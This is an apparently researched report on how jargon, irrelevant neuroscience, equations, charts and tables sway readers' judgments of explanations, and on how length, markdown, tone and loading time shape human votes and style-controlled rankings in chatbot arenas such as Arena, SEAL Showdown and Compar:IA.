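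The effect was smaller than for real jargon. Adding the direct and indirect parts gives about 0.4 points for the scrambled words and 0.3 for the social media posts, compared with about 0.8 for real jargon. The comparison is rough because the designs differed, particularly for the posts. Readers probably can't learn anything from an invented word like "bensatonicity" except that it sounds scientific. The larger effect of real jargon is therefore consistent with Meyer and Keil's suggestion that real technical terms give readers a useful hint, in addition to any illusion that invented words also produce.

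The gap-filling account could also explain why technical terms added nothing to the effect of plain talk about brains in Weisberg and colleagues' experiment. "Brain scans show" may already be enough to make readers think the missing cause is there. But the account doesn't fit Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' finding that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations. Any gaps in those short, good explanations don't seem to explain the result, because Cruz and Lombrozo's minimal explanations also had gaps and jargon didn't help them. Neuroscience may well have an appeal in psychology that general jargon lacks.

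Researchers disagree about what causes that appeal. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that the prestige of neuroscience doesn't easily explain it, and suggested that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. Helwig and Cloud replicated the effect in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Bias Likely Due to Relative Neuroscience Admiration* (2017) and favored admiration for neuroscience as the simplest explanation, though their report carries less weight because it is a conference poster.

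### Expertise, ease of reading and deference

The candy experiments also help test three other explanations. One is that jargon makes the writer seem like an expert, and people find experts' explanations more satisfying. If so, jargon should make complete explanations more satisfying too. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon raised perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, but raised satisfaction only for the circular ones, so perceived expertise alone can't produce the pattern. It might still contribute, because jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations, and readers may rely on a writer's apparent expertise mainly when the text gives them little else to judge.

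A satisfying explanation can also make the person giving it seem more expert. In *The Message or the Messenger*, a set of experiments, an expert witness's education and experience barely affected how satisfying mock jurors found the testimony. But when the researchers made the explanation more satisfying without materially changing its content, the jurors thought the witness had more expertise.

In *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, Leong and McKenzie found that people thought a speaker was more confident when a bad explanation included irrelevant neuroscience or statistics. In a second experiment, every explanation contained irrelevant neuroscience, and 216 people were asked whether one should use or ignore it. The two-thirds who favored using it rated good and bad explanations about equally (0.80 and 0.55), while those who favored ignoring it rated the bad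 ones much lower (0.78 and −0.74). People who are better at spotting circular reasoning may also be better at spotting irrelevance, so this doesn't show that using the neuroscience impaired anyone's judgment. But many people evidently count technical material as evidence on purpose, so reminding them to pay attention might not help.

Replacing plain words with jargon in a circular explanation lowered comprehensibility by 0.48 points but raised satisfaction by 0.40. If satisfaction depended only on ease of reading, it would have fallen too. In complete explanations, both measures did fall. Difficulty probably does lower satisfaction, but in a circular explanation jargon also seems to readers to fill the gap, which raises satisfaction by more.

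In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber describes nearly the opposite tendency, arguing that readers of celebrated intellectuals often think a text is profound when they have failed to understand it. Jargon didn't improve complete explanations, as it would have if obscurity impressed people in general. The satisfaction people got from meaningless words looks more like what Sperber describes. But his account depends on readers' trust in an authority, and the explanations in these experiments had no famous author, so the experiments don't test it directly.

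Deferring to a term one can't understand can be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a reader may treat jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that other people have. In some of their experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Deference becomes a problem when nobody consults an expert and a satisfaction rating is used instead of checking the explanation.

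### Two remedies

If jargon works by hiding gaps in an explanation, exposing those gaps should weaken its effect. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of exposing them. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the information needed to answer. In the other, 512 people read circular explanations, wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena, and then rated the originals again.

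| Remedy | Jargon's advantage before | Jargon's advantage after | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a follow-up question | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.17) |
| Writing one's own explanation | 1.08 | 0.54 | −0.55 (−0.72 to −0.37) |

The follow-up question and writing each removed roughly half of the advantage in satisfaction ratings that circular explanations with jargon had over plain ones, as calculated here from the published regression estimates. Part of the change came from people rating the plain circular explanations higher. After the follow-up question, ratings of explanations with jargon fell by about 0.22 points and ratings of plain ones rose by about 0.19. After writing, ratings of explanations with jargon fell by about 0.42 points and ratings of plain ones rose by about 0.13. Writing therefore did more to make people critical of the jargon itself.

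Neither experiment had a group that rated the circular explanations twice with no task in between, so some of the change may come from rating again. People who answered follow-up questions about complete explanations provide a partial comparison. Among them, jargon's advantage changed by −0.16, which is not clearly different from either zero or −0.41.

Most people couldn't reproduce the jargon they had read. Cruz and Lombrozo examined the usable explanations by 374 of the writers and found that 78% of those based on jargon contained none. Before writing, the people who later left out the jargon expected ratings about 0.8 points higher than people expected for explanations based on plain text. Their expectations had almost no relation to the ratings that 421 new readers later gave (r = 0.06). After writing, the correlation was still only 0.16. The new readers rated explanations that kept the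 jargon 0.92 points higher than explanations based on plain text. Part of this difference may be because better writers kept more of the jargon, but it suggests that jargon can still impress readers when someone who barely understands it passes it along.

Asking people to explain things has had mixed results elsewhere. An influential 2013 study reported that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how those policies work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered replications that did not find this effect. Political views are probably harder to shift than a rating of an explanation about candy, so these results aren't direct evidence against Cruz and Lombrozo's remedy. That remedy still needs an independent replication.

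### A proof with a missing step

Cruz and Lombrozo tested short scientific explanations on five topics, not proofs or calculations. They suspect that jargon can also hide other defects, such as an unspecified mechanism.

There is a short, complete proof that two odd square numbers never add up to a square. Every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two leaves a remainder of 2. No square leaves a remainder of 2, because odd squares leave 1 and even squares leave 0.

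Suppose a proof leaves out its middle steps and reads, "Add two odd squares. The result can't be a square." Most readers would notice that nothing connects the two sentences. The gap-filling account predicts that if the second sentence began "By a quadratic residue obstruction", readers who don't know the term would rate the proof higher, though the phrase adds no steps. It also predicts that adding the phrase to the complete proof would raise ratings little or not at all.

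A mathematician would see that the phrase names the right method and could fill in the rest, much as Meyer and Keil suggest. The mathematician would object if the phrase were "By a compactness argument", which has no obvious bearing on this problem, but a lay reader might be equally satisfied with either phrase.

How jargon affects readers' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones would depend on where the gaps are. If incorrect answers have more missing steps, jargon should raise their ratings more and make the two harder to tell apart. If correct answers skip just as many steps, jargon should raise both ratings and mainly make readers more willing to accept any answer. The account explains less about steps that are present but false. In the car problem, the false claim that two legs of equal length "count equally" leaves no visible gap, and a reader can accept it without any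 help from jargon.

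## Equations, charts and tables as signs of rigor

In the proof about odd squares, a technical phrase took the place of the missing steps. An equation could do the same, and readers have some reason to take it as a sign of care, because people who write equations have usually had to work something out. Charts and tables are also common in careful work. There are far fewer experiments on equations, charts and tables than on irrelevant neuroscience, and some of the best-known results have not held up.

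### A meaningless equation

After moving from pure mathematics to social science, Kimmo Eriksson suspected that researchers in his new field were too easily impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 American adults who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. He recruited them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 50 cents for about five minutes' work.

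Each person read the abstracts of two real, well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to the end of one randomly chosen abstract. The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model that "is developed to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

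Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. A person's preference for the foraging study would distort this difference, but such preferences should roughly cancel out because 100 people saw the equation in each abstract. The confidence intervals below were calculated for this report from the published averages and standard deviations.

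| Field of degree | People | Average gain with the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The 4.7-point gain is modest compared with the spread of individual differences, which had a standard deviation of 21. If those differences are normally distributed, about 59% of people would rate the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 50% if the equation made no difference. This effect is close to the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience.

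Eriksson predicted that people trained in the humanities and social science would be impressed, and that those trained in mathematics, science or technology would not. The results fit, and the gap between these two groups (7.9 points, give or take 6.4) is unlikely to be chance. The other two groups are too small to say much about. Eriksson counts medicine among the fields where the effect was absent, but that group had only 16 people. The largest gain, 13.9 points, comes from 31 people with a mixture of degrees, and it could easily be half or one and a half times as large.

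Mathematical training may not be what protected the first group. Eriksson points out that people with science degrees may differ from the others in other ways, and the experiment didn't test anyone's mathematical skill. Experience of reading research didn't protect people from the effect. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, were at least as impressed by the equation as people who had read 10 to 100.

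The experiment also can't show that the equation itself raised the ratings. The added sentence makes the abstract longer and claims that the researchers developed a mathematical model, which would be a real contribution if true. A reader who skipped the symbols might still have given credit for the model. To separate these explanations, Eriksson would have needed a version with the same sentence but no equation, and another with an equally long sentence about something else. Both abstracts described good research, so the ratings also can't show whether an equation makes people worse at telling good research from bad.

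In Eriksson's experiment, people judged two abstracts together, only one of which had an equation. Irrelevant neuroscience also had the most influence when people judged texts side by side, and the effect of an equation might be smaller when they rate a single text. No direct replication seems to have been published, so an often repeated claim about equations rests on one experiment that used one sentence, two abstracts and 200 online workers.

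### Papers with many equations

Stephen Hawking wrote that someone had warned him each equation in *A Brief History of Time* would halve its sales. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, looked for a similar effect among scientists. They counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading ecology and evolution journals published in 1998, and divided each paper's count by its number of pages. They also counted how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011.

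In Fawcett and Higginson's statistical model, each extra equation per page multiplies a paper's expected citations by a constant factor. For equations in the main text, the factor was 0.72, a drop of 28% (95% confidence interval 8% to 43%), so two extra equations per page would cut citations to about half (0.72 × 0.72). Fawcett and Higginson also divided the citing papers into theoretical and nontheoretical ones, according to whether their titles or abstracts contained a word such as "model" or "modeling". Citations from nontheoretical papers fell by 35% for each extra equation per page. Citations from theoretical papers showed no clear overall change, though long papers with many equations tended to get more citations from theoretical papers.

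Equations in an appendix had no detectable effect on citations, and Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving some equations there from the main text. But the estimate for appendices was imprecise. Its confidence interval for total citations runs from a 35% drop to a 52% rise, so it doesn't rule out a drop as large as the one for equations in the main text.

Other biologists soon objected. Gibbons (2012) repeated the analysis in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater* but allowed the effect of equations to differ between journals. This version fitted the data substantially better, even after a penalty for its extra terms. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than the other two journals, each extra equation per page was associated with about twice as many citations.

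Gibbons also questioned whether equations themselves put biologists off, since biologists may just be less interested in theory, which tends to come with equations. He argued that this lack of interest would be reasonable, because most proposed theories are probably wrong and only those with empirical support will catch on. Citation counts can't separate the two explanations without a measure of how theoretical a paper is, independent of its equations. In the terms used for chatbot votes, the equations are presentation, the amount of theory is substance, and the two vary together.

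Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, studied equations and citations in physics, where nearly everyone has mathematical training. They took the first 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, grouped them by equation density, and plotted the average number of citations for each group. Citations declined somewhat with equation density when they used the groupings from Fawcett and Higginson's graphs, but Kollmer and colleagues dismissed the decline because it was small compared with the error bars.

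Those error bars showed the standard deviation, which is how much individual papers differ. It stays large however many papers are included, because a few papers always get hundreds of citations. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with more papers, so a decline can be well inside such error bars and still be too consistent to be chance. Higginson and Fawcett (2016) made this criticism in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* and ran a formal analysis on the same data. They found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page.

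Higginson and Fawcett are probably right that physics papers with more equations get slightly fewer citations, but Kollmer's argument about the cause is stronger. He told Physics World, in *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016), that correlations like these can't show why such papers are cited less, and that theoretical and experimental fields may differ in size. A small field has fewer people to cite each paper, whether or not the paper has equations.

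### How equations could both impress and deter

In Eriksson's study, people without much mathematical training gave higher ratings to an abstract with an equation, while the citation studies found that nontheoretical papers cited articles with many equations less often. Both findings can be true even if the equations did cause the drop in citations, though they seem to point in opposite directions about similar people.

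One difference between Eriksson's study and Fawcett and Higginson's is the amount of mathematics. Eriksson put a single equation at the end of an otherwise readable abstract, where readers could skip it without losing anything. A reader who skips the equations in a paper with two per page may not be able to follow the argument. Fawcett and Higginson's data fit this explanation. Among papers shorter than ten pages, those with up to half an equation per page got as many citations from nontheoretical papers as those with none, while those with more than one per page got less than half as many.

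The readers also had different choices. Eriksson paid people to rate both abstracts, whereas biologists can skip a paper. Fawcett told Physics World that scientists may be skipping articles that take too much effort to digest. Someone can think a paper looks rigorous and still not read it. Citations measure whether researchers used a paper, and they may use a paper they consider less rigorous because they can follow it.

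Jargon had a similar double effect in the candy experiments, where it seemed to fill the gaps in circular explanations but made complete ones harder to read. If equations work the same way, they should help weak arguments most when the equations are few and easy to skip, and hurt strong arguments when the equations are dense and readers have to work through them. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment would have to vary the number of equations and the quality of the argument separately, and include some readers who are free to leave at any time.

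A rater judging a model's solution may not check the equations, either because the rater takes them as proof of care or because they are tiring to read. In either case, the rater would miss a sign error, though a rater who was impressed by the equations would probably give a higher score than one who was put off by them.

An equation can also make a mistake easier to find because, as Gibbons notes, equations are concise and unambiguous. The claim that the two legs of the car's journey "count equally" is vague, but (30 + 60) / 2 shows that the writer averaged the speeds without considering the time spent at each. A reader who knows that average speed is distance divided by time can see that the calculation includes neither distance nor time.

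### A bar chart for an imaginary drug

In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink had 61 people on Mechanical Turk read about an imaginary drug that boosts the immune system. According to Preston (2014), in *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, participants read that 87% of people would catch a cold without the drug and 47% with it. Half the participants also saw a plain bar chart of the trial results. Of those who saw the chart, 97% said the drug really reduces illness, compared with 68% of those who read only the text.

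Each group had about 30 people, so the 29-point gap amounts to roughly nine people's answers, and its margin of error is about 18 points either way. The other question asked people to rate the drug's effectiveness on a nine-point scale, and the chart raised those ratings only a little.

People who saw the chart had seen the figures twice, so Tal and Wansink ran a second experiment, with 56 people from an American university, in which the text-only group also read the figures twice. The chart group still rated the drug as more effective, although both groups remembered the figures equally well. The chart also had more influence on people who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science". According to The Journalist's Resource, Tal and Wansink concluded that people take a chart as a sign that a claim is scientific, even when they understand the chart and know that it adds nothing.

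A simpler explanation is that the chart made the gap between 87% and 47% easier to grasp. According to the text, the drug works, so "yes" is the right answer, and about a third of the people who read only the text got it wrong. A chart that helped them see the size of the effect would raise the share of "yes" answers without persuading anyone of anything false. People can remember two percentages without appreciating how far apart they are. Tal and Wansink tested only a true claim, so they couldn't tell whether charts made people readier to believe claims or better at telling true claims from false ones, a distinction central to signal detection theory. They would have needed a second drug that didn't work, with illness rates of, say, 87% and 86%. A chart should make that drug more believable if people trust charts because they look scientific, but less believable if charts help people understand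 the data.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested whether adding a chart makes text more persuasive. They ran four replications with 623 people recruited on two online platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though the effect was probably very small. Dragicevic and Jansen acknowledge that charts might persuade people under some specific conditions. But their results are a better guide than the experiment behind the famous 97% figure, because they had ten times as many participants.

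The original paper had a third experiment, with a chemical formula. Its 57 participants read about an anti-inflammatory drug that was "carbon-oxygen-Helium-and-fluorine based", in the wording Preston quotes, and half of them also saw the formula C21H29FO5. (The description was wrong, since the H stands for hydrogen.) Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for almost six hours on average, and the others for a little under four. Dragicevic and Jansen's summary of their replications mentions only charts, and theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in the same online atlas that covers the neuroscience studies. It therefore seems that no one has independently tested the formula result. Even a confirmed result would be weak evidence about mathematics, because a chemical formula contains no argument and participants were estimating how long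 a drug lasts, not judging whether a claim was true.

Wansink's record is another reason for caution. According to Retraction Watch's *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018*, Cornell found that year that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques. That finding covered his research in general and doesn't show that anything was wrong with this paper. Tal told Discover, in *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018), that he had designed, run and analyzed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalyzed one of the datasets and got the same results. As of March 2018, the journal had not retracted the paper. A reanalysis can rule out some arithmetic errors but can't make up for a small sample, so the failed replications matter more than whether the paper was retracted.

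### Charts that change minds

Charts that give readers new evidence may still persuade them. The World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018) describes survey experiments in which charts corrected people's factual misconceptions better than text did, so being persuaded by the chart made people more accurate. A chart of a trend can also include dozens of data points that a one-sentence summary omits, so the chart and the text may not present the same information. Farah and Hook made the same point about brain images.

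It's easier to hold the information fixed when comparing two charts. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues showed people bar charts with the same data but different styling, and asked how credible the message was. Color made charts more credible than grayscale, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoonish bars made them less credible. Because the data were the same, these effects come from presentation alone. Some of these judgments may still have been sensible, since outside an experiment a chart with hand-drawn lettering may well come from a less careful source. The results also don't show whether a chart is more credible than a paragraph.

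### Tables and precise numbers

There is hardly any direct evidence on tables. The most relevant experiment would present the same claims in a table and in prose, with some of the claims wrong, but no well-known psychological study seems to have done this. Researchers have more often compared tables with charts. In one online experiment, charts were about 8% more persuasive than tables for people without strong opinions on the topic, but this doesn't show whether tables are more or less persuasive than prose. Users' votes suggest that they like tables in chatbot answers, but the answers being compared rarely have the same content.

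A fair comparison would be easy to build, because the table in the car problem lists only a distance and a speed for each of two legs, which fit in one sentence: "The car drives 60 km out at 30 km/h and 60 km back at 60 km/h." Researchers could pair both the table and the sentence with a correct solution and with the incorrect one, then count how many people accept the solution in each of the four combinations. If the table raised acceptance of both solutions by similar amounts on the z-scale, it would only be making people more willing to accept solutions in general.

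The effect of a table could depend on which columns the writer chose. A table makes it easy to compare the numbers in a column, and in this table the two equal distances sit one above the other. That draws attention to the equal length of the legs, which the wrong solution relies on. A column of travel times would draw attention to the mistake. An average over many tables might therefore come out near zero even if individual tables helped or misled people a great deal.

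Precise numbers raise a similar problem. Someone who reads that the car averages 45.00 km/h might assume that the writer measured or calculated carefully, though the two zeros don't make the answer any less wrong. It is an open question whether such precision makes people accept faulty reasoning more often. The drug experiments don't answer it, because everyone in them read exact percentages. A useful test would show some people "about 45 km/h" and others "45.00 km/h", and do the same with the correct answer of 40. It would also have to account for precision sometimes being informative. A person who reports a speed to two decimal places has usually used a calculator, while a language model can produce the extra digits without calculating anything.

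## Length and markdown in human votes on chatbot answers

In the experiments on neuroscience, jargon and equations, psychologists kept an argument fixed and changed its presentation. People have cast millions of votes on chatbot answers to real users' questions, but the two answers being compared usually differ in substance as well as presentation. Analysts therefore use regression to estimate how much a vote depends on length and on *markdown*, the plain-text markup that produces headers, bold text, lists and tables on screen.

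### How arenas collect votes

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the two models are still anonymous count toward the rankings. After a vote, the visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, released a dataset in which about 30% of the votes came from these later rounds.

Arena filters votes before it fits a ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, one rule limits how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the visitor tried to identify the model, and a third excludes people whose voting looks arbitrary.

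None of these filters checks whether the winning answer was correct. The voter is the person who asked the question, and may have asked it because they didn't know the answer.

### Adding presentation to the ranking formula

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two models' scores, sA − sB. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for how differently the two answers were presented:

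P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ·Z)))

Z is a list of differences between the two answers, here in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. γ is a list of weights, one for each difference, and γ·Z is the sum of the differences multiplied by their weights. A computer estimates the weights together with the models' scores. This is style control. (Researchers had earlier used a similar regression to correct automated judges for length.)

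Suppose two models reason equally well, but the first includes a table in half its answers and the second never does. The first model wins 60% of votes when it uses a table and 50% when it doesn't. Overall it wins 55%, so the ordinary formula gives it a lead of 0.20. In the extended formula, Z is 1 when the answer has a table and 0 when it doesn't. The formula then fits the votes exactly with a weight of 0.41 on tables and equal scores for the two models, so the lead disappears.

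This works because the model sometimes leaves the table out. If it always used a table, Z would always be 1, and a weight of 0.41 with equal scores would fit these votes no better than a weight of zero with a score lead of 0.41. Estimates of γ therefore depend on models varying their presentation between answers. If the model adds tables only to answers with more content, the estimate of γ will also include the effect of the extra content.

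Length needs some care. Li and colleagues measured it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and divided the difference by the total:

Z_length = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

A difference of 20 tokens is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it doubles the length of a 20-token answer. Dividing the difference by the two answers' combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for the long pair and 20/60, or about 0.33, for the short pair, so the same difference counts 17 times as much for the short pair.

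### What Arena found, and what it does now

Li and colleagues wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and another small model, Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length influenced votes far more than markdown did.

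Those models are long out of date, but the weights may still hold, since LMArena found them fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. Li and colleagues also pointed out a limit that still applies. Including the steps in an answer to a reasoning question makes it longer and often better, and the regression can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of quality.

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". These are raw win rates, so they could partly reflect better models being more cheerful.

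When Arena controlled for tone and emoji as well as the earlier features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Developers can evidently optimize for votes directly, and presentation is one of the easier things to change.

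Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025, it noticed that presentation affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied the difference.

Arena uses the same technique for biases unrelated to presentation. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

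### Votes in the middle of a chat

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, collects votes from people already chatting with a model. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the company's chat application occasionally asks a user to compare the current model's next reply with another model's, with both models' names hidden.

An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (The figures don't add up to 100% because some comparisons end in a tie.) That is a large difference, but 2,000 tokens is a lot of text. These are again raw win rates, so they don't adjust for the possibility that models that tend to write long answers may also be better in other ways.

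Scale AI's version of style control uses the differences in length, in markdown and in loading time. Its ranks count how many models are clearly ahead, allowing for the margin of error:

| Model | Rank without controls | Length held equal | Markdown held equal | Loading time held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
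| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when length was held equal. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text without markdown. It gained four places when markdown was held equal, but was ninth again with all three controls together.

People also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, as people might with an equation. But the slow models were often ones that reason at length before answering, and the Claude versions that did this beat their faster counterparts on difficult prompts. The slower answers may therefore have been better.

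### The French arena

The most detailed study of presentation and votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,113 French-language votes on answers from 116 models. They left out ties. Because about 11% of conversations continued after the vote, they measured only the text on the screen when the person voted.

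For each pair of answers, they counted how many more bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji one answer had than the other. They divided each difference by its standard deviation to make the features comparable. The table shows how much the odds of winning changed with a difference of one standard deviation. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
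|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a percentage increase in the odds sounds larger than the resulting change in the chance of winning. In an even contest the odds are 1. An increase of 19% makes them 1.19, which is a 54% chance of winning (1.19 / 2.19). For a model that would otherwise win 75% of the time, the same increase raises the chance to about 78%.

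The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer with headers usually has lists and bold text as well, so the estimate for a feature analyzed alone includes the effects of the others. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, but that doesn't explain the drop for bold, because analyzing the formatting features alone in those same votes gave an estimate of 20.4% for bold. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 53%.

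Bold text mattered more than length in Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis, whereas length dominated in Arena's 2024 analysis. The two differed in their voters, languages, models and measure of length. Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in tokens without dividing by the total. When they split the votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, much as Li and colleagues' example of 20 and 40 tokens would suggest. A single weight for the undivided difference can't fit both groups well, and some of the effect of length may have been attributed to bold text.

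Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It had almost no correlation with length. It stayed important when Zilinskas and colleagues removed capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names, though the figure fell to 13.3%. They don't claim that voters enjoy a rich vocabulary, because an answer with more specific information also uses more different words. Vocabulary variety could therefore reflect substance as much as presentation.

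People who had exchanged several messages with the models seemed to care less about bold text. With every feature included, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The figures for vocabulary were much closer (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps headers and bold text help most when a voter has little else to judge by. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continue may ask different questions or have different habits from those who vote at once.

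The estimates for bold text also varied by subject, from 15% for education to 64% for politics and government, and were positive for all 14 subjects. The estimate for mathematical tasks was 16%, but it is based on only 1,472 votes and can't be distinguished from zero. Scale AI classed just 4% of its prompts as reasoning tasks. Arenas therefore provide evidence about presentation mostly for everyday questions, and little direct evidence on how people judge a proof or a calculation.

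### Adjusted rankings and outside benchmarks

Adjusting for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd place to 24th and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily and fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which rose 43.

These jumps are large even though the adjusted scores still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. When many models have nearly equal scores, a small change can move a model past dozens of others. The extra features made individual votes only slightly more predictable. The formula with formatting alone matched 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and the full version matched 64.2%.

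Compar:IA applies style control by default on its public site. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st with the control on and 47th with it off, while Mistral Medium ranked 28th with it on and 2nd with it off. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because of their existing opinions of the models.

For a better test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. These are four of the seven comparisons:

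| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combination of many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

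Adjusting the ranking for formatting slightly lowered its agreement with all seven benchmarks. If formatting had mainly won votes for weak models, the adjustment should have raised agreement. With so few models, though, each difference could be due to chance. Seven results in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the same models appear in several of the comparisons.

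The test also misses some of the models that matter most, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved far on the public site but have no matching entry in the Epoch index. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for better agreement and didn't find it, but the adjustment may still improve the ranking for models like these, and a modest overall improvement is possible too. Stronger models may also format their answers more, in which case the adjustment would remove some real quality. The researchers recommend that arenas publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

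### Weighing accuracy against length and tables

None of these analyses measures whether each answer was right. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, added an accuracy measure to 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style, length and tone. They then estimated how the accuracy score, 13 presentation features and the identity of the answering model affected people's choices.

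Accuracy had the largest effect, mostly because people avoided bad answers. With the model and the other features equal, the average user would choose an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time.

All else being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, that answer would be roughly three times as long. Together, these estimates imply that an answer scored 7 would get about 52% of the votes against a perfect answer a third of its length.

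With length and accuracy held equal, headers and lists had almost no effect, and bold text had only a small one. This agrees more with Arena's earlier finding that markdown was secondary than with the French results. Fradkin and colleagues used the logarithm of length, so doubling an answer counts the same whether it starts at 20 tokens or 500. This may have left less of the variation in votes to attribute to markdown.

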